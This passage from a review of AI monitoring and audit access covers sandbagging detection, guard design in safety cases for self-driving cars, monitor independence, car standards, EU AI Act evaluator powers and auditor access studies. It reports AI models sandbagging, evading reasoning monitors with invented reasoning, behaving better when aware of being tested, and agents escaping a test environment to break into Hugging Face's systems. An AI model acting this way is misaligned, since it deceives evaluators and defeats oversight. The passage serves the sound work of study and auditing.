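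A developer who wants to know what a model can do may only need to remove the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on the task before measuring its ability, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. This training requires permission to change the model, which a company can grant without revealing the weights or activations. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI already offered such training for GPT-3.5 through an interface.

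The result may not apply to models that hide abilities strategically, because the abilities of a password-locked model may be easier to restore. Taylor and colleagues also give no detection rates, because they had only ten models, including five from a trial round, and one team of investigators.

Other methods have similar limits. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a method that adds random noise to a model's weights. The noise can disrupt sandbagging more than the ability being hidden, but adding it requires access to the weights. The paper also cites a study in which models evaded monitors of their written reasoning 16% to 36% of the time by inventing false reasoning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary from model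 to model and generalize poorly to other kinds of deception.

### A safety case with separate guards

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote safety case templates for the British defence research agency Dstl. In these templates, a safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Their example is a self-driving vehicle with a camera system that recognises objects. The case has to show that the camera system works well enough, that guards detect when the vehicle leaves its safe operating range, and that a recovery action, such as slowing down or stopping, returns it to that range.

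They describe three kinds of guard. An environmental guard checks conditions such as light or weather. A behaviour guard checks that inputs and outputs stay within permitted limits. A health guard checks for signs that the model itself is close to failing. They classify attribution-based confidence as a health guard. It measures whether a label stays the same when the most important features are changed.

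Bloomfield and colleagues say that attribution-based confidence must not be the only guard. A model that has never seen a horse-drawn cart may label it a van and give every altered copy the same label, which results in high confidence in a wrong label. The environmental guard has to catch such inputs. Bloomfield and colleagues also see an advantage in treating the model as a black box, since the guard then works with many kinds of sensor and with models that are regularly updated. The black-box description fits the SHAP version better than the Integrated Gradients version, which needs the model's gradients.

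The templates also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. For example, the guard's confidence scores may lack validation, or the guard and the camera may perform poorly in the same situations. An attacker could also craft inputs that lower the confidence and force the vehicle to stop. For each defeater, the engineers have to add evidence, simplify the design or narrow the claim.

The templates do not show that attribution-based confidence is good enough for this role. In the digit test by Jha and colleagues, it flagged 30% of ordinary inputs. A vehicle that slowed or stopped that often would be useless, and might be dangerous to the traffic behind it. An engineer would have to measure the guard's recall on the vehicle's own failures, as well as its false alarm rate.

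The example claims for the whole vehicle are weak too. The 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles support a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues put the figure for conventional cars in the United States at about two. The gap is wide partly because few disengagements would have led to a crash, but the data do not show what fraction would have.

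### Should a monitor be independent of the model?

Several guards are safer than one only if they miss different failures. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five sensors each have a recall of 0.9 and fail independently, a majority vote among them has a recall of 0.991. For two monitors that each miss a share $p$ of failures, with a correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the share that both miss is

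$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each misses 10%, together they miss 1% when $\rho = 0$, 5.5% when $\rho = 0.5$ and 10% when $\rho = 1$.

One side of the dispute holds that a monitor should be separate from the model, because a monitor that reads the model's internals can have the same faults. If a network never learned to detect thin poles, its activations may be nearly the same whether or not a pole is in the road. No probe on those activations could then raise a useful alarm, but a radar could. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a confidence score computed as part of the model's own prediction is diverse enough to be the only monitor. In their example, they keep machine learning out of the guards because the guards need more assurance than the sensor.

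The opposing argument is that a separate monitor may generalize differently from the model and so miss its errors. SelfOracle, for example, can miss errors on left-hand bends that it rates as familiar but the steering network cannot handle. Stocco and colleagues made a version of this argument in favor of ThirdEye.

The evidence on ordinary errors mostly favours separate monitors. The ensembles in the driving re-test and the stronger language model in the study by Xiao and colleagues both did well without access to the failing model's internals. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage for a model's own activations, but it was small and limited to selected factual questions.

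Evidence from a model's internals also calls for caution because whoever trains the model shapes its activations and could deliberately tamper with them. In the sandbagging game, the first team's training caused false alarms in the probes. But black-box methods failed in the same game, so avoiding the internals was not enough to protect them.

Separate monitors can also fail together. A second camera does not help when the sun dazzles both, and networks trained on the same data may all fail to recognize a rare object missing from that data. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a different type of input and a different computer.

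Engineers can measure how often two monitors miss the same failures rather than assume the misses are independent. Suppose each monitor misses 30 of 300 independent failures. If the misses were independent, about three failures would escape both monitors. If 15 do, the pair misses about 5%, five times the rate predicted by multiplying the two miss rates. To support a claim that the pair misses fewer than 1%, the engineers can run both monitors on the same 299 failures and count a miss only when neither raises an alarm. This test requires the failures to be independent of each other, but not the monitors.

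### What car standards require

ISO 21448 covers cases where a car causes harm although nothing in it is broken, for example because its software misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle. The standard's goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies in the specification or in the system's performance (ISO, 2022).

According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the car-industry standards organisation ASAM, developers have to show that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting unknown, unsafe scenarios is low enough. These are claims about recall, error rates and familiar conditions, which black-box evidence can support.

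The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has separate sections on verifying a car's sensing, planning algorithm, actuation (the parts that move the car) and integrated system. A company could do all of this by testing each component's inputs and outputs, without looking inside a neural network.

*Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) examines how the SOTIF standard requires or suggests quantifying safety, and proposes improvements to the standard's terms and guidance. Two central terms are the acceptance criterion, which sets how much risk is tolerable, and the validation target, which sets what a test must achieve to show that the criterion is met. If the criterion were two crashes per million miles and crashes were independent, a car would have to drive about 1.5 million miles ($-\ln(0.05)/2$) without a crash to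 show with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion. A change to the software could make those miles irrelevant.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It covers harm from inadequate AI outputs as well as design errors and hardware faults. It also includes guidance on assurance arguments, which have the same purpose as the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues.

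### What EU law requires

A regulation amending the 2024 EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Its most important change, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), is the delay of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

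For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act already provides for internal access. According to the European Commission's page on *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The office can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code.

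Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, and may inspect and modify the model's state while it is running. They may receive every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

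Under the regulation, access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so white-box access is not always required. Measuring how often a chatbot gives wrong answers might need only an interface, while investigating sandbagging could justify access to the weights.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to give their evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to activations, gradients, raw output scores and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators should also get adequate access, with some exceptions. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should also minimise the risk of sandbagging, for example by training the model further.

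For serious incidents, the code requires a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A company could provide this from its logs. The code does not require the company to identify the internal computation that produced the outputs, and current attribution methods could seldom identify it reliably.

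### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues make the fullest case for white-box audits. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, usually much faster than by trying inputs at random. With access to the weights, they can also train the model further to check for hidden abilities. A developer who knows the black-box tests in advance can adjust the model's answers to those tests without fixing the fault, and auditors might detect this from internal evidence.

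They also argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave. The calculation with 299 failures is consistent with this because it assumes that failures in the test are typical of those in use, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for an input that the monitor misses. White-box methods offer no complete guarantee for large models either, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of a model's computation is hard to scale.

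One of their examples weakens the case for access to the audited model's internals. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an openly available model, then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor with only black-box access can do the same, though less reliably.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access. An auditor who sees only the training data or the design cannot tell how the finished model behaves, because the same data and design can produce very different models. Queries test the model that people will actually use. They add that queries expose fewer trade secrets, require less technical skill and allow the same test for many systems. However, they do not claim that queries are always enough, and they conclude that no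 form of access is best for every purpose.

They go too far in saying that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. A sandbagging model breaks that guarantee, and so does a developer who tampers with the answers. Cen later helped to test such tampering in a study that measured the value of access directly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied what each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was:

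| Audit task | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Reduces the error by 0.01–0.03 | Reduces the error by 0.04–0.10 for larger auditors |
| Detect that a developer reported the model's response to a different input | AUROC starts at about 0.50; the raw score adds 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model |
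| Detect lies by language models | The hidden layer nearest the output adds 0.13 AUROC; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | 30 times more examples add 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

The fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, so extra queries help an auditor more than access to the model's internals does. The tampering test nearly reverses this, because the developer chose a false response that was plausible for the query, and an auditor who saw only the final prediction could do no better than guess. However, both tests used small classifiers with five inputs, and the developer did not try to fake the activations.

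Two features of the lie test favour internal access. The auditors without it received only compressed word counts, a poor substitute for a language model that reads the text. The activations could also reflect the instruction to lie, which the text shown to the auditors omitted, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. With full access and the most data, the AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, where the model changes its answer under pressure, output probabilities worked better than hidden layers. An auditor who lacks examples of the right kind of lie may therefore gain little from deeper access.

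Developers can run internal checks that few outsiders can. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported suppressing internal representations linked to the model's awareness of being tested. Misbehaviour then became more common in some tests. This suggests that the ordinary results made the model look somewhat safer than it was, which would be hard to discover from its answers alone. An outside auditor without similar access has to rely on the developer's account of how it ran the check.

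Companies have reasons to refuse such access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, or even its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also argues for going beyond black-box evaluations and discusses safeguards for remote evaluators. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run white-box tests either through an interface to the company's own servers or in a secure room on its premises. They compare the secure room to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

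Except where the EU's new powers apply, access still depends largely on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists some exceptions to the usual black-box access, including tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by the American and British governments' AI institutes. Goyal and colleagues describe how limited access was in a recent case. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They did not have even black-box access to the main model involved, because they could not query it.
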